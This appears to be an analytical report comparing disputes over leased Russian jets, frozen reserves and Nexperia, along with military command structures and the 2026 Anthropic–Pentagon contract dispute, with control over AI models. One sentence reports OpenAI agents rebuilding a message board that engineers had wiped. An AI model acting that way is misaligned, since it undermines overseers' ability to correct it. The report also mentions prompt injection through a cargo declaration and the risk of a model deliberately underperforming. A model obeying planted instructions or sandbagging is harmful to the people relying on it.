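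RAND's two highest security levels call for protected environments that resist physical attack, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Nvidia does not promise such resistance. A developer that fears a hostile government would therefore be unwise to rely on encryption alone, and would still need to consider which country its weights are in and who guards the building.

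## Title without possession: Russia's leased aircraft, its frozen reserves and Nexperia

States and companies have already fought over valuable things that one side owned and the other held. In 2022 Russia kept several hundred jets that belonged to foreign leasing companies, while Western governments froze reserves that belonged to Russia's central bank. In 2025 a Dutch court took away the Chinese owner's voting rights in Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and managers at Nexperia's Chinese plants stopped following instructions from headquarters.

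These conflicts are only loosely natural experiments, because disputes that owners and holders settled quietly never became news. But in each conflict, the same party owned similar property on both sides of a border, so we can compare what happened to it.

| | Leased aircraft | Central bank reserves | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Foreign leasing companies | Russia's central bank | Wingtech, a Chinese company, through its subsidiary Yuching Holding |
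| Custody | Russian airlines | Euroclear, a Belgian depository, and other foreign institutions | Headquarters for the European plants, local managers for the Chinese ones |
| Operational control | Russian airlines | Euroclear manages the cash, within limits set by the EU | Divided in the same way as custody |
| Veto | Russia over exports, foreign authorities over airworthiness and parts | The EU and other Western governments over transfers | The Dutch minister over company decisions, China over exports |

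### The jets that stayed in Russia

A company that leases out a jet keeps title to it, while the airline flies it, maintains it and pays rent. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying about 500 jets that belonged to foreign lessors. The EU banned aircraft leasing and the supply of parts to Russia and gave lessors until 28 March to end existing leases. The lessors cancelled the leases and asked for their aircraft back.

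On 10 March Russia banned the export of aircraft. Two days later Bermuda, where most of the jets were registered, suspended their certificates of airworthiness because it could no longer oversee their safety. Under international rules, an aircraft needs a valid certificate to fly between countries. Russia then passed a law that let its airlines put the jets on the Russian register and keep flying them, although an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two countries under the main aviation treaty.

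Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical support. Russian airlines stripped some jets to repair others and bought parts through middlemen in countries that had not joined the sanctions. This was expensive and probably made flying less safe, but it kept the fleet flying. In June 2025 most of the aircraft in the main English court case were still in Russia and carrying passengers, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025). Foreign authorities could therefore veto international flights much more effectively than domestic ones.

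The lessors' title was equally good for every jet, but they had far more success reclaiming those outside Russia. In March 2022, Russia's transport minister said that 78 aircraft had been seized abroad. Lessors could ask a foreign court or airport to hold a jet that had landed there, but nobody in Moscow would hold one for them.

### How the lessors got money

Some lessors were able to sell their jets to the Russian side, which already had them. In September 2023 AerCap, the world's largest lessor, received $645 million from a Russian insurer for 17 jets and five spare engines leased to Aeroflot and its subsidiary Rossiya. Russia financed such deals largely from its sovereign wealth fund. It had a reason to pay because its airlines still wanted to fly abroad, where a jet with a disputed owner could be seized. The lessors' title had therefore kept some bargaining value.

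Other lessors claimed on their own insurance. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), a summary of the London judgment, covers 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion. Each lessor had an "all risks" policy, which excluded war and certain acts of government, and a "war risks" policy, which covered them. Each group of insurers argued that the other should pay. The all-risks insurers were liable if the airlines had kept the jets for commercial reasons, and the war-risks insurers were liable if the Russian government had caused the loss.

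Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Pay Up for Jets Seized by Russia, UK Judge Rules* (2025) reports that some insurers denied there had been any loss, because Russian airlines were still using the planes. Mr Justice Butcher ruled that the lessors had lost their aircraft on 10 March 2022, when Russia banned their export, and that the war-risks insurers had to pay. He also found that EU and US sanctions did not prevent payment.

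AerCap won $1.035 billion for 116 aircraft and 15 engines, according to PropertyCasualty360's *UK court permits war risk insurers to appeal Russia jet ruling* (2026). It had sought about $2 billion under its all-risks policy, but its war-risks cover was limited to $1.2 billion. Several other lessors settled with some or all of their insurers before or during the trial, as Browne Jacobson's *Russian aviation dispute* explains.

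On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed Fidelis, Lloyd's and Chubb to challenge the judgment. *War risks insurers permission to appeal*, by 7KBW, the chambers of one of Fidelis's barristers, lists among the issues whether there had been a "total loss" at all. Earlier that month the court had refused to hear a separate challenge about interest, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Russian aircraft policy claims update on permission to appeal applications*.

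The lessors recovered money much more readily than aircraft, but the London judgment enforced their insurance contracts, not their title against Russia. The insurers had taken premiums for this risk and had assets the court could reach. An owner without such a policy would have had to rely on a Russian settlement or on repossessing its jets outside Russia.

### Reserves as entries in someone else's ledger

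A country's foreign reserves may include gold in its own vaults, but much of the rest consists of claims on foreign governments and banks. Suppose a central bank buys a German government bond for €1 billion and keeps it in an account at Euroclear, which records electronically that the bond belongs to the central bank. When the bond matures, Germany pays, and Euroclear adds €1 billion in cash to the account. To spend the money, the central bank sends Euroclear an instruction, and Euroclear deducts the amount from the account and transfers it.

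If Euroclear does not carry out the instruction, the central bank cannot make the payment itself. In Hohfeld's terms, the bank has a claim and Euroclear has a duty. A government can block the reserve by forbidding Euroclear to perform that duty, without seizing anything or changing the name on the account.

Western governments froze about €300 billion of Russia's reserves, roughly half the total, within days of its invasion of Ukraine. Euroclear held most of it, about €185 billion by late 2025. Russia kept control of the gold in its own vaults, although sanctions made it harder to sell. Its central bank owned both the gold and the foreign bonds, but only the bonds required someone else's cooperation to use.

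As Russian-owned bonds matured, cash built up at Euroclear, which earned about €6.9 billion in interest on it in 2024. Under its terms, Euroclear owes customers no interest on such cash, so the EU treats the profits as separate from Russia's property. Since 2024 the EU has taken almost all of Euroclear's net profits from these assets for Ukraine, partly to repay loans of about $50 billion from the G7 countries. The EU has in effect redirected the income, one of Honoré's incidents of ownership, while recognising that the principal still belongs to Russia.

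On 12 December 2025 the EU blocked Russia's reserves indefinitely. Until then, all its member states had to renew the sanctions every six months, so any one of them, such as Hungary, could have released the money by refusing. A week later, EU leaders failed to agree on a plan to use the cash for a large loan to Ukraine. Belgium feared that it and Euroclear would have to pay if Russia later won in court, and other countries would not give the guarantees it wanted. Instead, the EU decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the financial markets, while reserving the right to use the Russian assets to repay it.

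Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow the same month. In May 2026 the court awarded it the full 18.2 trillion roubles it had asked for, and later allowed immediate enforcement. The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) reports that Euroclear called the closed trial "fundamentally unfair" and brought its own case in Brussels, arguing that only Belgian courts had jurisdiction. The state news agency RIA Novosti's *Суд в Москве отклонил кассационную жалобу Euroclear на взыскание по иску ЦБ* (2026) puts the award at about €200 billion in seven currencies. Euroclear lost an appeal in July, which brought the judgment into force, and another on 22 October.

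The judgment has not given Russia access to its account in Brussels, but it puts other assets at risk. Euroclear holds more than €15 billion for its customers in Russia, less than a tenth of the award. HNonline.sk's *Moskovský súd potvrdil verdikt proti Euroclearu* (2026) calls the July ruling largely symbolic, but notes that Moscow may try to seize Euroclear's assets in "friendly" countries outside the EU. The Moscow Times' *Russian Firm Wins $194M Lawsuit Against Euroclear in Moscow* (2026) describes a similar award to a little-known financial shell company.

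### Nexperia's two halves

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its plants in Hamburg and Manchester process silicon wafers, which other plants cut into chips, package and test. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from its plant in Dongguan, China, the head of the Chinese unit said in a September 2026 interview for Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The European and Chinese plants could not easily work without each other.

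On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which the government had not used since 1952. The minister suspected that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech, was improperly moving money and technology abroad. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that the order let the minister block or reverse company decisions while regular production continued. The order was a veto in the strict sense because the minister could not use it to run the company.

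A week later the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, went further at the request of some of Nexperia's directors. It suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, published in February 2026, states that the shares "are and remain the property of Yuching Holding". Yuching has lost only its majority of votes, for the duration of the case. The court left it one share so that it could attend meetings and receive information. Wingtech therefore still owned the whole company but could no longer choose who ran it.

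China responded on 4 October by prohibiting Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain products, as Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) reports. The resulting shortage alarmed carmakers around the world. In November China promised to let exports resume as part of a trade deal with the United States. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, calling China's measures "a show of goodwill" in the government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The timing suggests that the export ban had also given China considerable leverage. Nexperia still has to tell the minister about transfers of production resources and knowledge between its sites, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

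The court's measures stayed in force after the minister backed down, so Wingtech did not get its votes back. Headquarters did not regain control of the Chinese plants either. In November 2025 Nexperia accused its Chinese units of ignoring instructions, refusing to pay for wafers, opening unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating their corporate seals. Chinese companies use seals to sign contracts and official documents, so managers who have the seal can often bind the company even if its parent objects. Headquarters legally owned the Chinese subsidiaries, much as Wingtech owned headquarters, but neither owner could get its instructions followed.

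By the time it made these accusations, the Dutch side had already stopped supplying wafers to Dongguan and was selling some directly to customers. Its Chinese unit turned to local manufacturers, and by July and August 2026 the unit was making trial batches on larger Chinese wafers. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, reports mass production less than 11 months after the cut-off. The report relies on the unit's top executive, who had reason to sound confident. Meanwhile, the Dutch side expanded in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers.

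The split was expensive for both Nexperia and Wingtech. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts, although its 2025 sales barely fell. Wingtech's revenue dropped 94% in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026).

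Each side has also turned to the courts. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia (2026) said the freeze covered stakes in Chinese subsidiaries and did not affect its daily operations. By November Nexperia was demanding $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

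On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. According to Wingtech's summary, cited in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), most violations carry fines of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. It also says the court-appointed officials proposed leaving it the Chinese companies and selling control of the rest to outside investors. The officials deny that they are currently trying to divide Nexperia. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, says the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

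### What made each asset easy or hard to hold

In all three conflicts, whoever had the asset on friendly territory kept it. The conflicts differed in how much use the holder got from the asset and what the holder lost by keeping it.

| | Leased aircraft | Central bank reserves | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyability | None | Copying the ledger would not produce any money | None for the plants, but designs and know-how can spread |
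| Dependence on outside supply | High, but middlemen can provide many parts | Low | High on both sides until each finds substitutes |
| Compensation for the owner | Insurance payments and Russian settlements | A Moscow judgment that Russia has not been able to enforce in Belgium | None so far, though Wingtech may bring a claim under an investment treaty |
| Holder's exposure to retaliation | Seizure of jets on foreign routes | Lawsuits and seizures in Russia, and possibly in third countries | Lawsuits, fines and frozen assets in the other side's territory |

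Exposure to retaliation does not seem to make a holder give the asset back. EU law barred Euroclear from releasing the reserves. But exposure did have some effect on what the holder's side was willing to do next. Belgium's fear of lawsuits helped defeat the plan to lend Ukraine the cash, and Russian airlines' fear of losing jets abroad gave Moscow a reason to buy the planes.

### Servers compared with aircraft

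Servers are like leased jets in that nobody can copy them, the local government can forbid their removal, and whoever holds them needs spare parts and technical help. The Russian airlines' experience suggests that withholding parts would degrade a seized server hall over several years but would not quickly stop it.

An airline that wants to fly abroad has to put its jet within reach of foreign courts, but a server can work for years without leaving the building. A server's owner would therefore have fewer chances to recover it and less to offer the holder in a settlement. Delay would also hurt the owner more. When the London judgment came, 39 months after Russia's export ban, many of the jets still had years of service ahead of them. An accelerator can lose much of its commercial value in that time, so its owner would want insurance that pays quickly.

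Model weights are a poor match for the leased jets, because a developer whose weights were taken would usually still have its own copy. The insurers' argument that Russia's use of the jets did not amount to a loss would therefore be much stronger for weights. A useful insurance policy would have to cover lost secrecy or sales as well as loss of the file.

### Access to a model compared with reserves

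A ministry that uses a closed model through the developer's online service is in a position similar to that of Russia's central bank. It may have paid in advance and have an excellent contract, but each request runs on someone else's servers. The developer can reject requests without entering the ministry's building, and a government can order the developer to do so.

However, the ministry may be able to switch to another model, perhaps one it can download, while Russia had no comparable replacement for its blocked money. If the ministry had a copy of the weights, it could also run the model on its own machines, whereas a copy of Euroclear's records would not let Russia pay anyone, because a payment depends on other banks accepting it. Encrypted weights are closer to reserves, since a copy is useless while the key holder refuses to cooperate.

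### An AI company divided like Nexperia

Nexperia is the best comparison for a developer with engineers in one country and data centres in another. Local managers could take over a data centre, change the passwords and ignore headquarters, as Nexperia's managers in Dongguan did. The host country's government might protect them even if every court in the developer's home country ruled against them.

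The outcome would depend on whether the local managers could read the weights. Dongguan needed a steady supply of wafers and had to find another source when headquarters cut it off. A data centre with readable weights could keep running the same model without any such supply. Headquarters could withhold new versions, but this would hurt only gradually, as rival models improved. Without a readable copy, the managers would at first be worse off than Dongguan, because they would have machines but no model to run. They could then load an open-weight model in much less time than the months Dongguan took to replace its wafers, although customers might not want that model.

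China's export ban was powerful because carmakers needed physical products from Dongguan and could not quickly get enough of them elsewhere. A government that cut off a data centre's foreign users would have the same leverage only if other sites lacked the capacity to serve those users.

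## Directing a running model, compared with military command

Nexperia's headquarters lost all control of its Chinese plants. But a developer or customer can lose only part of its operational control over a running model, because people direct a model by several means, usually held by different parties.

### The levers of operational control

Suppose the customs ministry hires a software company, or integrator, to build an application on the developer's model. A customs officer assigns a task by asking the model to assess a container. The integrator's system prompt sets out what the model should look for and how it should report. Tool permissions determine whether the model may only read the cargo database or may also order an inspection.

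Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can alter behavior that prompts change only unreliably. Whoever chooses the version decides when a new model replaces the old one, and the new model may respond differently to the same prompt. Access lists determine who can use the service. Monitoring means reading the model's requests and actions to check whether it is following instructions.

| Lever | Developer | Integrator | User |
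|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks | Trains the model to refuse some kinds of task | Decides which tasks the application offers | Asks about a particular container |
| System prompt | Can add instructions that outrank the integrator's | Writes the standing instructions for customs work | Usually cannot see or change them |
| Tool permissions | Decides what kinds of tool the service supports | Connects the database and limits what the model may do in it | May have to approve an inspection |
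| Fine-tuning | Trains the model and decides whether customers may train it further | May train it on old declarations, if the developer allows this | None |
| Choice of version | Releases and retires versions | Picks one of those on offer | None |
| Access lists | Can suspend the integrator's account | Issues accounts to customs officers | None |
| Monitoring | Can inspect traffic, unless a contract or encryption prevents it | Keeps the application's logs | Sees the answers |

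A developer can suspend an account in seconds, while retraining a model and testing the result may take weeks. A developer can also limit access to selected users. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company offered two tiers of its Daybreak security service to "approved defenders" in August 2026. An integrator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines takes over most of the developer's controls, but it starts with a model whose behavior comes from someone else's training.

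### Whose instructions come first

Developers train their models to rank instructions from different people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls this ranking a "chain of command". Root rules have the highest authority, and no message can override them. They are mostly prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to create weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI can also give system-level instructions, which may vary with the product or the user's age.

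"Developers" come next, which is OpenAI's term for customers who build applications, such as the ministry's integrator. Their instructions outrank those of users. Guidelines rank lowest, and even the context can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Text from tools and quoted documents has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it some. A smuggler's instruction to "clear this container" in a cargo declaration should therefore have no effect.

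The integrator may not know all the instructions its model has received, because OpenAI may add system messages that the integrator cannot see. OpenAI may also withhold the model's reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, noted that under an earlier version whoever was at the top level could change the other rules. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec puts root rules beyond the reach of system messages, but OpenAI still writes both the root rules and its own system messages. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further revision on 18 August 2026.

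OpenAI trains its models to follow the chain of command, but acknowledges that they do not yet fully behave as the document describes. An integrator therefore cannot rely on the chain of command as they would on a password check.

### What American commanders may order

American joint doctrine, which covers operations involving several armed services, also separates the authority to direct forces from the authority to maintain them. Most US forces belong to combatant commands, each responsible for a region, such as Europe, or a function, such as special operations. The commander of each has an authority, also called combatant command, to organise its forces, assign tasks, choose objectives and direct operations, joint training and logistics. The commander cannot delegate or transfer this authority as a whole.

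Operational control includes organising forces, assigning tasks and choosing objectives, but not logistics, administration, discipline, internal organisation or unit training. Tactical control is narrower. It covers the detailed direction of movements needed for an assigned task, such as where aircraft fly on a particular mission, but its holder cannot give a unit a different function. Commanders can delegate both kinds of control.

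Administrative control covers personnel, equipment, training and discipline. The army, navy and other services normally keep it over their own people and can delegate it to their own commanders. In a support relationship, a common superior orders one commander to help another. The commander receiving help sets targets, timing and priorities, while the commander giving it chooses the forces and methods. Joint Staff J7's *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017), a paper by American military trainers, describes joint forces as depending on access to each other's capabilities rather than ownership of them.

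According to the U.S. Army's *Understanding OPCON*, commanders have routinely broken up units attached to them because they mistakenly believed that operational control allowed it. A ministry could make a similar mistake by assuming that permission to direct a model includes permission to retrain it.

### What countries lend to NATO

*AJP-01*, NATO's main statement of doctrine, reserves full command, which covers every aspect of operations and administration, to each country over its own forces. Countries lend NATO commanders only operational command or operational control. A commander with operational command can assign missions and move forces from one formation to another. A commander with operational control can direct forces only for specific missions, usually limited by function, time or place, and cannot use parts of a unit separately.

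NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) adds that each country sets conditions on the transfer and keeps authority over discipline. Commanders cannot delegate more authority than they have received. Similarly, an integrator cannot allow customs officers to do what the developer has forbidden.

| Relationship | Can its holder delegate it? | Closest AI arrangement |
|---|---|---|
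| Full command (NATO) | A country delegates only the lesser forms | A developer trains, hosts and directs its own model |
| Combatant command (US) | No, only lesser forms | A national AI agency assigns models to ministries and allocates computing power, while developers train them |
| Operational command (NATO) | Yes | A ministry can move a model to new work or lend it to another department |
| Operational control (US and NATO) | Yes | A ministry sets tasks and tool permissions, while the developer trains and updates the model |
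| Tactical control (US and NATO) | Yes, in US doctrine | A customs officer directs one search within the application |
| Administrative control (US and NATO) | Yes, in US doctrine within a service | The developer trains and updates the model, and a cloud company maintains the machines |
| Support (US and NATO) | A common superior establishes it | The developer's own team uses a model to find flaws in the ministry's software |

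Support fits least well, because a ministry and a foreign company have no common superior to settle their disagreements. In the most familiar commercial arrangement, the customer has operational control and the developer has administrative control. Armies have long experience of disagreements between the holders of these two kinds of control.

### Pristina airfield, 1999

In June 1999, as NATO troops prepared to enter Kosovo, about 200 Russian soldiers drove from Bosnia and reached Pristina airfield first. General Wesley Clark, NATO's American supreme commander in Europe, wanted to block the runways so that Russia could not fly in reinforcements. Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, the British commander of the NATO force, refused, telling Clark he would not start a third world war for him.

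Both men called their own countries. The head of the British armed forces backed Jackson, and Washington did not insist. British troops never blocked the runways. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria refused to let Russian transport aircraft cross their airspace, so the reinforcements did not arrive.

Clark was Jackson's superior in NATO, but Britain could veto the use of its own soldiers. A developer exercises the same kind of power when it disables an application after a ministry has given the application a task the developer doesn't want it to do.

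### Caveats in Afghanistan

The British refusal came during a crisis. In Afghanistan, many governments set limits in advance, called national caveats, on how their troops could be used. Germany's parliament confined German troops largely to Kabul and the north, with exceptions for temporary help elsewhere. At a summit in Riga in 2006, several governments relaxed their caveats, and allies agreed to help one another in emergencies.

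According to NATO's doctrine, every multinational force has a national chain of command alongside the allied one, and "all partners have a voice, some have a vote and others a veto". The doctrine tells commanders to learn the national caveats before planning a mission.

A developer's published usage rules resemble declared caveats because a ministry can plan around them. Officers in Afghanistan complained of undeclared caveats, which they discovered only when a contingent refused a request. A ministry has the same problem if a model unexpectedly refuses a task that the contract permits.

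### Who commands South Korea's army

In July 1950, weeks after North Korea invaded, President Syngman Rhee placed South Korea's forces under the American general who led the United Nations Command. But Rhee still gave them orders. In June 1953, hoping to prevent an armistice, he ordered South Korean guards to release about 27,000 prisoners of war. The guards obeyed, although their camps were under the UN Command.

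In 1978, operational control passed to a combined command, also under an American general. During the coup of December 1979, South Korean officers moved troops under that command into Seoul without the American commander's permission. South Korea took back peacetime control in 1994, but agreed that the combined command, which answers to both governments, would direct designated forces in a war. The two governments repeatedly postponed the return of wartime control, and in 2014 they made it depend on South Korea's military capabilities instead of a fixed date.

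These episodes were exceptions, and on most days South Korean units followed the combined command's plans. They suggest that operational control is reliable for routine work but weaker when the people who train, promote and punish a force want something else. In AI, the developer has the nearest equivalent of that influence. The delayed handover also suggests that a ministry's right to take over a model in an emergency is of little use until the ministry has engineers who can run it.

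### Nuclear weapons with two keys

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States stationed 60 Thor nuclear missiles in Britain. Britain owned the missiles and Royal Air Force crews operated them, while the United States owned and kept custody of the warheads. Both governments had to approve a launch. At the site, a British officer had one key, and an American officer had a second key that armed the warhead.

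NATO's nuclear sharing divides the work differently. American personnel guard bombs at bases in several European countries, and pilots from those countries would deliver some of them. Only the US president can authorize their use, but an allied government can refuse to let its aircraft fly.

| | Thor missiles in Britain | Shared bombs in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the warheads | United States | United States, on allied bases |
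| Delivery | British crews | Allied pilots and aircraft |
| Authority to release | Both governments together | The US president |
| Who can block use | Either government | The United States, or the ally whose aircraft would carry the bomb |

The United States had legal custody of its nuclear weapons in Europe, but its physical control over them was once weak. In 1960 a visiting congressional group found allied jets in Germany loaded with American nuclear bombs, and the main visible safeguard was a single American sentry. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for weapons in Europe to physically enforce American custody.

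Requiring two governments to agree makes sense for nuclear weapons because an unwanted launch is far worse than a delay. For a hospital or port that depends on an AI model, an unwanted shutdown may be as damaging as an unwanted action. If running the model required several holders of a split encryption key to agree, the hospital or port would need a fallback for when too few did.

### Where the comparison fails

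Soldiers must obey lawful orders under the law of one country, which can imprison them for refusing. An AI supplier must do what its contract and the applicable law require, but it can decline to renew the contract, or break it and pay damages. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic concerned how far a supplier's terms can limit a government customer. A multinational force is a better comparison than a single army, because no NATO commander can compel a member state to contribute troops. But each soldier in such a force still has a government to obey, while a supplier may be subject to conflicting laws in several countries.

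A military force also cannot be copied. American doctrine forbids two commanders from having the same command relationship over the same force at the same time, since a brigade cannot follow two plans at once. Two ministries can direct separate copies of a model without interfering with each other, if they have enough accelerators. The comparison therefore works better for a particular deployment, with its own prompt, tools and machines, than for the model as a whole. A developer also cannot recall copied weights the way a country can recall troops it has lent.

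Models and soldiers may both refuse orders, and armies expect soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful ones. But thousands of copies of a model may refuse the same request for the same reason, while one soldier's refusal need not spread. When a model refuses because of what OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls "hard rules", its refusal works like a veto that the developer exercised during training.

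Other refusals may be mistakes, and a model may do something nobody asked for. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after engineers had wiped it, and no rival commander had ordered them to. A military scheme fits such cases poorly because it assumes that disobedience comes from a person whom a superior can question, replace or punish. An operator can restrict or shut down a model, but correcting its habits usually requires retraining, which perhaps only the developer can do.

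### Why use military terms at all

Despite these failures, the military scheme separates three powers that the phrase "the ministry controls the model" does not: choosing a task, carrying it out, and maintaining whatever does the work. It also shows that someone can delegate one power and keep another, which is how most AI services operate.

NATO's practice of stating conditions before a transfer is worth copying. The customs ministry's contract could let the ministry direct the model for cargo screening at named ports until a fixed date. It could require the developer to list as caveats the tasks the model is known to refuse, keep the current version available for a set period, and give notice before changing any higher-ranking instructions. It could also name the people who may suspend the service and say how quickly they must explain why.

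Such terms would show the ministry which means of control it lacks while it still has time to train engineers, obtain a second model or keep enough customs officers who can read a cargo declaration themselves. The terms would not make a foreign supplier obey.

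## Anthropic and the US Department of War: did contract terms amount to a veto?

In early 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the US Department of Defense, disagreed with the American AI supplier Anthropic over contract terms. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything the law allowed. Anthropic would not permit two uses, and officials accused it of seeking a veto over the armed forces.

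### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Department of War began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

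Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

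Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The two sides therefore had little practical disagreement for the time being. They mainly disagreed about who would decide whether Claude could be used for these purposes if the department's intentions changed.

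### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

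Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

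On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with the company and had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. They did not reach one, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and the company estimated that those actions could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

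### What the Defense Production Act could have done

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defense and fulfil them before other orders. It is simplest to apply when a company already sells the product and the government wants its order filled first. Hegseth's threat went further because he wanted to remove conditions the seller had attached.

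Federal regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term, and that a model trained for autonomous weapons was a product it did not make. The department could have replied that Anthropic already supplied Claude Gov, and that restrictions negotiated with one customer were not regular terms. No court had to rule on these arguments, because Hegseth chose the designation instead of a priority order.

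Even a successful order might have helped the department less than it hoped. Officials can check whether a company has delivered a file, but it is much harder to check whether reluctant engineers have done their best work on the next model. Compelling Anthropic would also have given the department more reason to worry about what the company might put into future versions.

### Who held what

Judge Lin found that Anthropic supplied Claude to the department or one of its main contractors and had no further role in deployment. The company could not see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not interfere with the model. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic had to train a replacement. The department and outside cloud companies would test the replacement, and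 the department would then decide whether to install it.

| Form of command | Anthropic | The department and its contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Whatever rights the law recognises in Claude's weights | Permission to use the model |
| Custody | Its own copies | The deployed copies |
| Operational control | Training the model before delivery | Setting tasks, writing prompts and choosing when to install a new version |
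| Veto | Two contractual bans, and the choice not to supply more models | Rejecting a version after tests, or removing Claude |

The usage policy was therefore "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Most of the evidence for this came from Anthropic's own executives, who had an interest in the outcome. But the department had Claude on its systems and could have looked for a way for Anthropic to get in, and its lawyers produced no evidence of one.

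The government also changed its argument. Michael had warned in his risk assessment that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration to the court on 17 March, but a second declaration a week later discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually said that access to the running model was not the department's "true concern".

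### Why the department objected

The department's best argument about the contract was that limits on the armed forces should come from Congress, the courts and voters, not from Anthropic's unelected directors. If every supplier added its own limits, commanders would have to know which software they could use for which lawful operation, and lawyers might still be arguing over the meaning of "autonomous" during a missile attack.

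Michael gave two examples of the problem. He said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Judge Lin correctly described this as an offer to permit exceptions, but requiring a phone call would give the company a say just when the department needed to act. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. That example is weaker, since Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

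The other argument was about whether the department could trust future versions of the model. Nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation, and tests cover only the situations that testers think of. At a court hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A developer that disapproves of a lawful use might train a model to do it badly, and the department might not find out until it relied on the model in combat. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, puts the department's case in terms of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

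This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on its distrust of the company's leaders. Its conduct suggests that it did not distrust them much. Besides Michael's email, Judge Lin cites news reports that in April the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

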